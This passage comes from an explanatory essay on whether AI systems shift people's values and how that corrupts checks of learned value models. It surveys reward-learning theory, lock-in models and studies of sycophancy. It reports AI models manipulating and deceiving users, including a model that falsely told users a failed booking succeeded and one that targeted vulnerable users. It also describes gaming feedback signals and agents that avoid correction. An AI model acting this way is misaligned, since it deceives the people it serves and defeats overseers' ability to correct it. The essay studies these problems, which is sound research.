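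A longer training horizon discourages influence that people later rate poorly, which a check against their later answers might have caught anyway. It doesn't discourage influence that people come to endorse, which the same check would miss.

### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Bob's AI knows from the start how each version of him would score its actions. Older work considers an AI that is still learning what it should want and can affect what it learns. Such an AI already has provisional values, and these can give it a reason to manipulate the learning process. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) calls this problem *motivated value selection*.

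In Armstrong's deliberately absurd example, an AI considers it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask for guidance first. It already knows the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided, cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

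An AI that wanted a particular answer could also choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use leading questions. The experiments on question order suggest that leading questions would often work.

Armstrong proposes a condition he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. Whatever the AI does, the probability it expects to assign later to a set of values being correct must equal the probability it assigns now. An AI that knows it would hear "cake" must therefore already favour cake, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. The condition must also hold given any further fact. Otherwise the AI might keep its overall probabilities at 50–50 and still avoid learning, for example, that whichever option is harder is the right one. Armstrong says it isn't clear how to build an AI that meets the condition.

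### The robot and its parents

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea into two properties of a learning process. The process is *unriggable* if the AI's actions don't change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might learn. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the AI's control determine which reward function is correct, so that its actions can only reveal which one it is.

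In their example, a robot on a small grid must learn whether to be a banker or a doctor. Some money lies one step north and a stethoscope one step south. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 for either career. The robot's father is one step west and its mother two steps east. The robot takes the answer of whichever parent it asks first as final, and if it asks neither, it gives the two careers equal weight. The researchers treat the mother's answer as correct.

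| What the robot believes about its parents | Learning process | What it does | Score it expects | Score by the mother's answer | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Riggable | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
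| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the robot chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It walks to its mother and back to hear an answer it could already predict, although going straight to the money would have scored higher on both reward functions. In the second row, it behaves like the AI in the cake example, because an honest answer would leave it with a goal worth only 1.

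In the third row, learning is unriggable because neither parent is more likely than the other to say "banker", so the robot can't push the result towards the easier career. It asks its father just because he is nearer. But when the parents disagree, its choice of which parent to ask still determines which career it pursues, and it pursues the wrong one.

Unriggability guarantees that the AI's best policy is never certain to do worse than some alternative by every reward function it might learn. This guarantee is modest. In another of the researchers' examples, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the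 AI makes the swap.

An uninfluenceable process rules this out if someone has correctly specified which facts settle the goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, though it may involve strange mixtures of the original reward functions. Uninfluenceability alone therefore doesn't show that the AI is learning what anyone meant it to learn.

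The researchers make a process uninfluenceable by a method similar to using the values people would have had without the AI. Suppose the AI's goal is whatever is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now. The AI can write that note itself. If its goal is instead whatever the note would have said if nobody had switched the AI on, forging a note doesn't help it reach that goal.

This approach has two drawbacks. The AI has to estimate what would have happened, which is as hard here as it was for Alice. People also lose most of their ability to correct the learning process once it is running, because Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify at that stage will almost certainly be riggable. If Alice changed her instructions because her assistant taught her something true, an assistant built this way could ignore the new instructions, since she would never have given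 them without its influence.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

A less demanding proposal lets people change the reward function but gives the AI nothing to gain by changing it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses an AI that scores every imagined future by its current reward function. Such an AI would gain nothing by making Bob easier to please, because it would still score the whole plan as Bob would have before the change.

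In one example, a robot should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The robot can also alter its reward function by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner changes its reward function so that both rocks and diamonds count, and collects both.

The first version of the proposed AI takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. It leaves the special squares alone, but it avoids the user, because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks. The second version plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions. It neither seeks corrections nor avoids them. This makes it easier to correct, but it also means the AI doesn't prepare for a change in its reward function. For example, it might push the diamonds somewhere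 unreachable while fetching rocks, and then be unable to do what the corrected reward function requires.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the second version has no reason to influence its reward function if that function depends only on the state of the world and affects the world only through the AI's own actions. A program on a server might meet the second condition, but a person's values don't, because people act on them. Suppose Alice's current values give a high score to her eating vegetables. An AI that judges everything by those values could still choose to change what she likes so that she eats them. The man whom an AI frightened into drinking more water is a similar case. The proposal removes the incentive to make the reward function easier to satisfy, but the AI may still change people's values as a means to something their current values favor.

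*Constructive Alignment* suggests limiting influence directly. At each step, developers would measure the distance between the preferences they expect people to have with the AI and those they expect under a baseline policy. They would cap this distance at each step and in total over a period. If they can't observe preferences, they could compare what people would choose in some fixed situation. Unlike a ban on all influence, this would allow a therapist or tutor to have some influence. But a cap on distance alone doesn't distinguish a step towards conspiracy theories from an equally large step away from them, and somebody still has to choose the baseline.

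### What trained language models have done

All of this concerns what the best policies would do. Training may fail to find them, so a system can have an incentive to influence people and never act on it. A system can also influence people without an incentive to, as the assistants that made people's priorities more personal may have done. Experiments are therefore needed to show what trained models do.

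Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the situations, but within a few rounds it had learned harmful ways of earning approval. These were of different kinds:

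- When users asked political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever they seemed to believe, however extreme.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, it left out the drawbacks. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

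Only the last is much like Bob's case, since the model got more reward by changing what the person did and how they later judged it. The researchers themselves call that set-up unrealistic. In the other two, the model exploited tastes or blind spots that the simulated users already had. Such ratings are a poor reference even if nobody's values change.

When only 2% of simulated users in therapy-like conversations would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to single them out from clues about their character and treated everyone else properly. A check that averages over all users could easily miss this. If the model's predictions were wrong for all of those users and unchanged for the rest, overall accuracy would fall by at most 2 percentage points.

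Williams and colleagues tried several remedies, with disappointing results. Even when standard safety data made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

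These experiments are two years old and used small models. The main ones lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to produce much more harm. The results therefore support the warning about short horizons but don't test the prediction that longer horizons will make influence worthwhile.

### Feedback from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which Meta trained a chatbot partly on reactions from real users. People could attach a heart to an answer, and did so about once in a thousand messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to an ordinary chatbot or to one of two versions trained with a moderate or a larger weight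 on hearts.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight (0.1) | Larger weight (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart when they were ending a conversation. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving, sometimes in every message. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

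The reward model had looked like an excellent check before this training because, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how many hearts users gave. But none of those versions had been trained directly for hearts. When the researchers trained for them, users gave more, as the reward model predicted, but a heart became a less reliable sign of a good answer. The study shows that a model can game real people's feedback, but it didn't measure whether their values changed.

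Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can strengthen one such habit. *Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes towards high reward. Training increases sycophancy on a given question exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average factor than answers that correct the user. If a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time before training, and the average factor is twice as large for agreeing answers, it will agree two thirds of the time afterwards.

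To see how often this condition might hold, the researchers took questions in which a user expressed a false belief. For each one, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

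Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible. They haven't tested the minimal penalty in a full training run, but they cite earlier work in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy. A more basic obstacle for moral questions is that the penalty applies only where somebody has established that the user is wrong. Developers can establish that a date is mistaken, but they can't establish in the same way that Alice is wrong about how much her health matters.

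Training can make a model sycophantic because raters already prefer agreement, so sycophancy alone is not evidence that the model has learned to alter people's values. Sycophancy may still alter them, for instance by giving users fewer reasons to reconsider their views.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

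The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was the company's own early assessment, and several things had changed at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed. Still, the episode is what we would expect from Shapira and colleagues' analysis if users tend to reward agreement.

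OpenAI's checks had mostly looked good. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. Such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A favourable result was therefore weak evidence that the model was serving users well. OpenAI has since said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good.

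OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts whether anyone's values changed during those few days, and people can like a flattering chatbot without their values changing. The episode is evidence that training on approval can go wrong at scale, but it isn't a real-life version of the Bob example.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if users tire of flattery or come to distrust it, as with clickbait. But some users may grow to like being agreed with, and judge the chatbot more favourably the longer they use it. Training for their long-term satisfaction would then reward the chatbot for changing them in this way.

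## Can a model pass the check because people have moved towards it?

A learned value model can come to agree with people either because it has learned what they think or because their views have moved towards its predictions. An accuracy score doesn't show which has happened, because it measures only how often the predictions match people's views.

Suppose a model correctly predicts 60 of Alice's verdicts on 100 everyday situations in January and 80 in June. The developers may have retrained it and corrected 20 predictions, or the model may be the same and Alice may have changed 20 of her verdicts to match what it predicted in January. If the developers kept a copy of the January model, they can test it on Alice's June verdicts. If it also predicts 80 of them correctly, her verdicts have changed.

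That doesn't show why she moved, since people can move towards a model that has no influence on them. Delphi's training judgements date from near the peak in American support for same-sex marriage. If support returned to that level, Delphi's accuracy on the subject would probably improve even if nobody consulted it. The agreement is a misleading sign of learning whether or not the system caused the change, but only a system that influences people can improve its score by changing them.

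### A user, an assistant and a changing world

The mathematical model that Tomašev and colleagues built to study value lock-in can also be used to study checks. It treats values as positions in a space, so that the distance between two positions measures how much the values differ. Three positions change over time:

- V, the user's values
- M, the assistant's model of the user's values
- E, the environment, meaning the values that would serve people best in current circumstances

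For a single user, leaving out friends and random changes of mind, the equations are:

rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

The user is pulled towards the assistant's picture of them with strength α, and towards whatever suits their circumstances with strength w. The assistant meanwhile updates its picture at rate λ. If λ is 0.1, it closes a tenth of the gap between that picture and the user at each step. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the equations it moves the user.

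Now let the environment drift at a constant speed v. Eventually the user and the assistant's model both trail behind it at fixed distances, and all three move at speed v. For M to move at that speed, λ(V − M) must equal v, so:

distance between the user and the assistant's model = v/λ

The user also moves at speed v. Putting the distance just found into the first equation gives v = −αv/λ + w(E − V), and therefore:

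user's lag behind the environment = v(α + λ)/(λw)

The assistant's pull, α, affects the user's lag but not the distance between the user and the model. The table uses the default values from the researchers' simulations, v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Distance between user and model | User's lag behind the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
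| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

A developer who compares the assistant's model with the user's current values finds the same small error in every row, even though the user in the last row is six times as far behind as the user in the first.

A stronger pull from the model brings the user closer to it only temporarily. The pull also slows the user down, so the environment gets further ahead and pulls the user harder, until the user is moving at speed v again and is as far from the model as before.

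Tomašev and colleagues draw the design lesson that any constant pull leaves people worse adapted to a drifting environment. The lesson about checking is an inference from their equations. The check is still useful because it detects an assistant that learns slowly. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the distance between user and model from 0.02 to 0.004. With α at 0.5, it also cuts the user's lag from 0.24 to 0.08. A developer who improves the score by making the assistant learn faster therefore also helps the user, but the score doesn't measure how hard the assistant is pulling.

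The same is true if the assistant controls some of what the user finds out. In one extension of the model, the user adapts to a mixture of the real environment and the assistant's picture of the user. With an equal mixture and α at 0.1, the user's lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18, while the distance between the user and the assistant's picture of them stays at 0.02.

### Who closes the gap?

The two causes of agreement are easier to separate if we leave out the environment. If the user's values start at 1 and the assistant's model wrongly puts them at 0, then according to the equations the gap closes at rate α + λ, where λ comes from the assistant learning and α from the user moving. The user's values and the assistant's model end up in complete agreement at λ/(α + λ).

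| Assistant's pull (α) | Where they end up | Share of the gap closed by the user | Steps for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Half | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | Five sixths | 1.2 |

All three assistants eventually get a perfect score, and the most influential one gets there fastest. If a developer tested them after a few steps, the most influential assistant would score highest, having taught its user most of its own mistake. The assistant that had not influenced its user would score lowest.

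When the equations include the environment again, such a user recovers once the environment stops changing. Tomašev and colleagues describe strongly influenced users as trapped after a sudden change in circumstances, but their simulation covers only 120 steps after the change. With the default values, the remaining distance eventually halves about every 14 steps without any pull, every 31 steps with α at 0.1, and every 89 steps with α at 0.5. These users are locked in in the sense that they revise very slowly, and the researchers prove that the system always settles eventually.

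Recovery is no longer complete if the assistant has fixed values of its own. In another extension, the developer's chosen values also attract the assistant's model. This is probably closer to today's commercial chatbots, which companies train to follow written principles as well as to suit their users. Suppose circumstances favour 1, the developer's values are at 0, nothing is drifting, and the user and the developer attract the model equally strongly (0.1 each, chosen for illustration). The positions then settle as follows.

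| Assistant's pull (α) | User's values | Assistant's model of them | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Influence made no difference to the score under steady drift, but here it improves the score. In the first row, the developer would find a large error and correctly conclude that the assistant misrepresents its user. In the last row, the assistant learns in exactly the same way, and the error is a sixth as large only because the user has moved towards the developer's values.

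Influence can also improve the score by slowing down a whole society. Laws and institutions partly follow what people already think, so if assistants slow changes in everyone's opinions, the environment may change more slowly too. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If the environment follows public opinion with a strength of 0.05 (again an illustrative figure), it drifts at half its original speed when assistants have no influence and at a seventh of its original speed when α is 0.5. The distance between users and their assistants' models falls from 0.01 to about 0.003 because the assistants have less change to keep up with.

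### Does this depend on the model's assumptions?

In the model, some set of values is always best for the circumstances, so falling behind is always a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this can be wrong. If society is drifting towards abandoning human rights, an assistant may protect people by holding them to their earlier values. People who regret the recent fall in support for same-sex marriage would presumably have welcomed an assistant that slowed it.

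Checking has the same problem without this assumption. Suppose E is just where people are heading, for better or worse. With the default values, a user would trail E by 0.04 without the assistant's pull, and trails it by 0.24 with α at 0.5. The assistant's influence has therefore left the user's values 0.20 away from where they would otherwise have been. Comparing the assistant's model with the user doesn't reveal this difference, whether the influence is good or bad.

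A second assumption is that the assistant always pulls its user towards the user's earlier values. This follows from treating the assistant's model of the user as a running average of those values, but there is little evidence for it. In one experiment described earlier, a chatbot could weaken political views but not strengthen them. In another, three companies' assistants all made people's priorities more personal, which looks more like a pull towards a common point than towards each user's own past.

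This assumption doesn't matter much for the check either, because the distance v/λ comes only from the second equation, which describes how the assistant learns. If a user's values move at a steady speed, whatever the reason, a model that updates at rate λ will trail them by that speed divided by λ. An assistant that keeps learning will therefore end up close to its user's values, wherever it has pushed them.

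The assistant's pull multiplies the user's lag by 1 + α/λ, so the size of the effect depends on how fast people move towards the assistant's picture of them compared with how fast the assistant learns. If α is a hundredth of λ, the lag grows by only 1%. Nobody has measured this ratio, and the model's steps don't correspond to a set length of time. The eight-week experiment in which covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point suggests that the pull may often be weak, at least for opinions on economic policy. The equations are also linear and give every user the same susceptibility, so they can't describe a chatbot that affects a few people strongly and most people hardly at all.

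### The trust trap

One might expect users to abandon an assistant that was holding them back. Tomašev and colleagues explain why they might not. In their model, the probability that someone relies on the assistant depends on how well it matches their values:

probability of use = e^(−γ × distance²)

Here the distance is between the user and the assistant's model, and γ measures how sensitive users are to a mismatch. With the default γ of 5 and a distance of 0.02, the probability is 99.8%, whether the user's lag is 0.04 or 0.24. The researchers call this a *trust trap*. If the user and assistant fall behind together, they still match, so the user sees no reason to stop. The user's check is in effect the same as the developer's and fails for the same reason.

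Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape. The researchers represent it by multiplying γ by 1 − s, where s runs from 0 (no sycophancy) to just below 1. When the distance between user and model has grown to 0.5, the user relies on the assistant 29% of the time without sycophancy, but 78% of the time when s is 0.8. Unlike in the basic trust trap, the user now doesn't notice a large mismatch. A developer could find it by measuring the user's values directly, but probably not by relying on the user's satisfaction.

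Tomašev and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which trust leads to more use and more use leads to more influence. Their main equations leave out this loop because they hold α fixed however often the person uses the assistant. Usage affects only how well off the person is, through the tasks the assistant does for them. In the model, someone who had stopped using the assistant would still be influenced by it. The model shows why trust might persist when it shouldn't, but not that trust strengthens the influence.

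The researchers propose weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user falls behind the environment. This works well in the simulations, where the environment's position is known. A real developer would need some other measure of where the user ought to be, and the researchers acknowledge that only indirect signals would be available.

### What happens in real conversations

Equations can't show whether people take on an AI system's values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models rate the conversations on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". In a test, over 95% of the ratings were within one step of a human's, although that is a lenient standard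 on such a short scale.

The ratings covered three kinds of what the researchers call *disempowerment potential*:

- *Reality distortion potential* is the potential for a conversation to give someone false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a delusion.
- *Value judgement distortion potential* arises when someone hands moral judgements over to Claude.
- *Action distortion potential* arises when someone lets Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages for them.

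Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The severe rate for each of the other two kinds was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. But these averages include many conversations about programming, where even moderate cases were uncommon. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. A check on moral judgement would draw on conversations like these much more than on requests to fix code.

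In most of the cases involving value judgements, someone asked whether they had been in the wrong, or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a confident verdict. People rarely pushed back. If a developer later asked such a person to judge the partner and compared the answer with Claude's, the two would probably match. That wouldn't show that Claude had correctly predicted the person's own view, because the person might be repeating Claude's. Or the person might have already made up their mind and only wanted someone else to agree.

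People also tended to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, about 80% got a thumbs-up, and the share was higher among those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, so it isn't simply that people rate conversations about relationships more generously. A developer who used these ratings as the reference would grade the conversations with greater disempowerment potential as better than average.

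Users' apparent preference for disempowering answers may not carry fully into training. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the reward model scored highest neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers by much.

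### Distortion or moral learning?

A conversation can have the potential to distort someone's value judgements without doing so, and people can change their minds during a conversation for good reasons. Sharma and colleagues therefore count Claude as having actually distorted a person's value judgements only when the conversation contains clear evidence that the person took on a value or moral stance from Claude and later regretted or disowned it because of Claude's influence.

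If the person instead thought about Claude's view and came to feel that it expressed their own values, the rule treats the change as genuine moral learning. It does the same when someone changes a moral judgement after learning that they had the facts wrong. This is a reasonable way to avoid condemning every conversation that changes someone's mind, and it leaves people in charge of their own values. But it also means that a change never counts as distortion if the person continues to endorse it, so the rule would not object to the change in Alice, whose assistant soothed her until she was content with fast food.

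Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of value judgements in the 1.5 million conversations, but they warn against concluding that there was none. Their results on factual beliefs suggest how much the rule could miss. For beliefs, they required evidence that the person had adopted a false belief through the conversation, but not that the person regretted it. They found this in 0.048% of conversations. Most of those people showed no regret and kept their false beliefs, for instance that someone was secretly watching them, so the researchers would have missed most of these cases if they had required regret.

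They didn't need to rely on regret to identify a false belief about surveillance, because such a belief can be false whatever the person thinks of it. They had no comparable standard for values, so they relied on the person's own later judgement. This works when someone half-heartedly adopts a view and later changes their mind. But the more completely someone's values have changed, the less likely they are to object, and so the less likely the rule is to detect the change.

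The ratings reflect this difference. Conversations in which people adopted false beliefs received thumbs-ups more often than average. Those with actual distortion of value judgements or actions received them much less often than average, which is to be expected because the definition included regret.

Even with a perfect rule, the study couldn't have estimated Claude's influence. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they couldn't know what people had thought beforehand or whether they had regrets a week later. They also had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't talked to Claude. Someone who asked Claude to confirm that an ex-partner was toxic might have got the same answer from a friend.

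The ratings also have limits. They come from people who chose to give them, they apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a less obliging answer. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, but the researchers can't tell whether Claude changed or different people began giving ratings. Using Claude models as judges may also be a problem, because if they share the moral views of the model they are rating, they might judge a one-sided verdict to be good sense.

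### When everyone consults the same model

In the basic model of Tomašev and colleagues, each person has an assistant that learns only from them. In practice, most people share a few large systems that learn from many users at once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a language model learns people's beliefs and repeats them back, and that people take this as confirmation. The next version would then learn from people who have become more confident, and the variety of views in the population would shrink.

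They first show mathematically how a group could end up agreeing on something false. Everyone is trying to estimate a quantity, and each person makes their own imperfect measurements. They report their estimates to an AI system, which combines them and sends the result back. People treat the result as an independent second opinion, although it already contains their own. They therefore count their own evidence twice, report a firmer opinion, and count it again in the next round. The early errors never wash out if:

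number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

The group is certain to find the true value below this threshold and certain not to above it. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth. With 100 people, trust slightly above 0.1 in both directions is enough to cross the threshold. In the researchers' numerical simulations above the threshold, the group always became confident of a false value. Comparing the AI with its users would then reveal little wrong, because both would be relying on the same recycled evidence.

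The threshold is less worrying than it looks because people may trust a pooled opinion less when the pool is large, as Qiu and colleagues point out. People also check facts elsewhere, and AI systems learn from sources other than their users. The argument applies to moral views only if there is a correct answer, or at least a view people would have reached by thinking separately.

In a second simulation, 100 artificial people repeatedly consulted an artificial authority about four topics from an internet debating forum. After 200 rounds, opinions on each topic had gathered near one extreme. But a small language model played both the people and the authority, with instructions to consult the authority and trust it to a set degree. The simulation therefore illustrates the hypothesis but isn't much evidence that real people behave this way.

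For evidence from real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered access to ChatGPT's models. It covers about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on ideas about morality, politics or religion. To do this, they arranged millions of concepts in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches, and calculated how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. The score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

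If the hypothesis is right, variety should decline over time. It declined among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend should also turn downwards when the website switches to a new version of a model, because the new version was trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches the researchers could examine. Other measures mostly showed the same result, but were mixed for the last GPT-3.5 switch.

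Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the change didn't just come from different people using the site. All six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). They call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

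The method assumes that other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend must come from the new version. That is plausible, but a new version differs from the old one in more than the age of its data. It might be better at some tasks, and people might then use it more for those. The bends are some evidence that a model's version affects what people write about, but much weaker evidence that the model had learned people's opinions and was feeding them back.

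The study also measured the variety of topics, not agreement with the model. Two people who argue for opposite sides on abortion may use many of the same concepts and so count as similar. Someone who adopts the model's opinions on a wide range of new topics would count as more varied than before. To find out whether people were moving towards the model, researchers would have to record both people's and the model's answers to the same questions before and after an update. Qiu and colleagues suggest going further with a randomised experiment in which a browser extension would alter the chatbot's answers for only some users.

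## Which changes in values are legitimate?

A randomised experiment can show that a chatbot changed people's values, but not whether developers should then check the chatbot's learned value model against the new values or the old ones.

Developers need an account of *legitimate value change*, meaning change that leaves the new values with authority to judge the AI. Discarding every judgement that anyone has influenced would leave almost nothing, since people get much of what they value from parents, teachers, friends and books. Discarding only the judgements that AI has influenced would keep more, but it would lose some of the best. Suppose a chatbot tells Alice that her brother's new medicine can make people irritable, and she stops blaming him for snapping at her. Her new judgement rests on better information, and a developer who ignored it would be grading the model against her earlier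 misunderstanding. But if developers accepted every judgement, Alice would decide whether an assistant had done well even after it had soothed her.

### Why the scores can't settle it

Bob's turn to conspiracy theories and Diana's return to exercise have identical scores, so any objective that prevents Bob's change also prevents Diana's. Carroll and colleagues infer that no general objective can reliably separate manipulation from welcome growth.

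Carroll and colleagues agree that their result partly depends on what the scores leave out, such as the falsity of the conspiracy theories. Developers could try to add what is missing, but Carroll and colleagues expect them to miss a good deal when they infer scores from people's answers, so two morally different cases could easily end up with similar numbers. A designer could correct the scores in Bob's case by hand, but this is much harder for a social media feed, which may draw people towards hobbies, holidays and political parties at once. The feed can't avoid influencing people, because anything it shows has some effect. Its designer therefore has to decide which of those shifts are acceptable, and must justify that decision with reasons from outside the mathematics.

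### The value change problem

*The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of essays by Nora Ammann, offers an argument about where to look for that reason. The argument has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can affect how human values change.

To defend the first premise, Ammann (2023, *Premise one*) describes several kinds of value change. Someone who becomes a vegetarian after deciding that animals matter morally has replaced a value. Someone who admires courage may come to admire compassion as well. And someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things may come to think that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. These are real changes only if they could have gone differently. Otherwise, the later value was there all along and merely unfolded. Ammann thinks unfolding can't explain every change,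 because people keep meeting situations they have never considered. Artificial wombs, for example, would raise questions about parenthood on which few people already hold even a hidden opinion.

A sceptic might say that people's values never change, only their means of satisfying them. Someone who wants a yellow box because it contains chocolates will lose interest once it is empty, but will like chocolates as much as ever. Ammann replies that one can always explain a change by inventing a deeper value, such as pleasure, and that an explanation that would fit any change can't predict which changes will happen. This reply works against an appeal to pleasure, but less well against someone who names a specific value and predicts that it won't change. The dispute matters little for checking, because learned value models predict verdicts on things like lies, kidneys and fast food, and those verdicts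 change whether or not a deeper value stays fixed.

Ammann supports the second premise with an example of two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he hears in the music what his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Most people will object to how Elsa came to love jazz, but not to loving jazz itself. Legitimacy in Ammann's sense therefore concerns how a change came about, much as a government's legitimacy may depend on its procedures rather than on whether its policies are good.

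The experiments described earlier support the third premise, at least over short periods. Ammann concludes that an AI system can do wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. Prevention is easier to overlook. Suppose George asks an assistant to suggest a hobby, and it looks for one that best fits the values he already has. It may be very good at finding things he would enjoy now but poor at leading him to things he could learn to love. He then has fewer chances to change, even though nobody has manipulated him.

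Drawing on John Stuart Mill, Ammann defends calling this a wrong on the grounds that people have often been mistaken about what is valuable, so they should protect their freedom to change their minds. The charge may seem excessive while George also has friends and a library, because a dull suggestion then hardly threatens that freedom. The threat would be real if the assistant chose most of what he read and whom he met.

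### Self-determination, and people who bind themselves

Ammann distinguishes Daniel's case from Elsa's by how far each of them determined the process, including whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then took that control away. The criterion allows for degrees, and Ammann places a third example somewhere between these two. A video service keeps recommending clips about jazz to Finley, who becomes obsessed with it. Finley wasn't looking for a new passion, and the company designed its recommendations largely to make money. But nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app.

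The criterion is problematic when people restrict their own later choices. *Transformative Experience*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. In Parfit's full version, the man also signs a document that will give his land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it.

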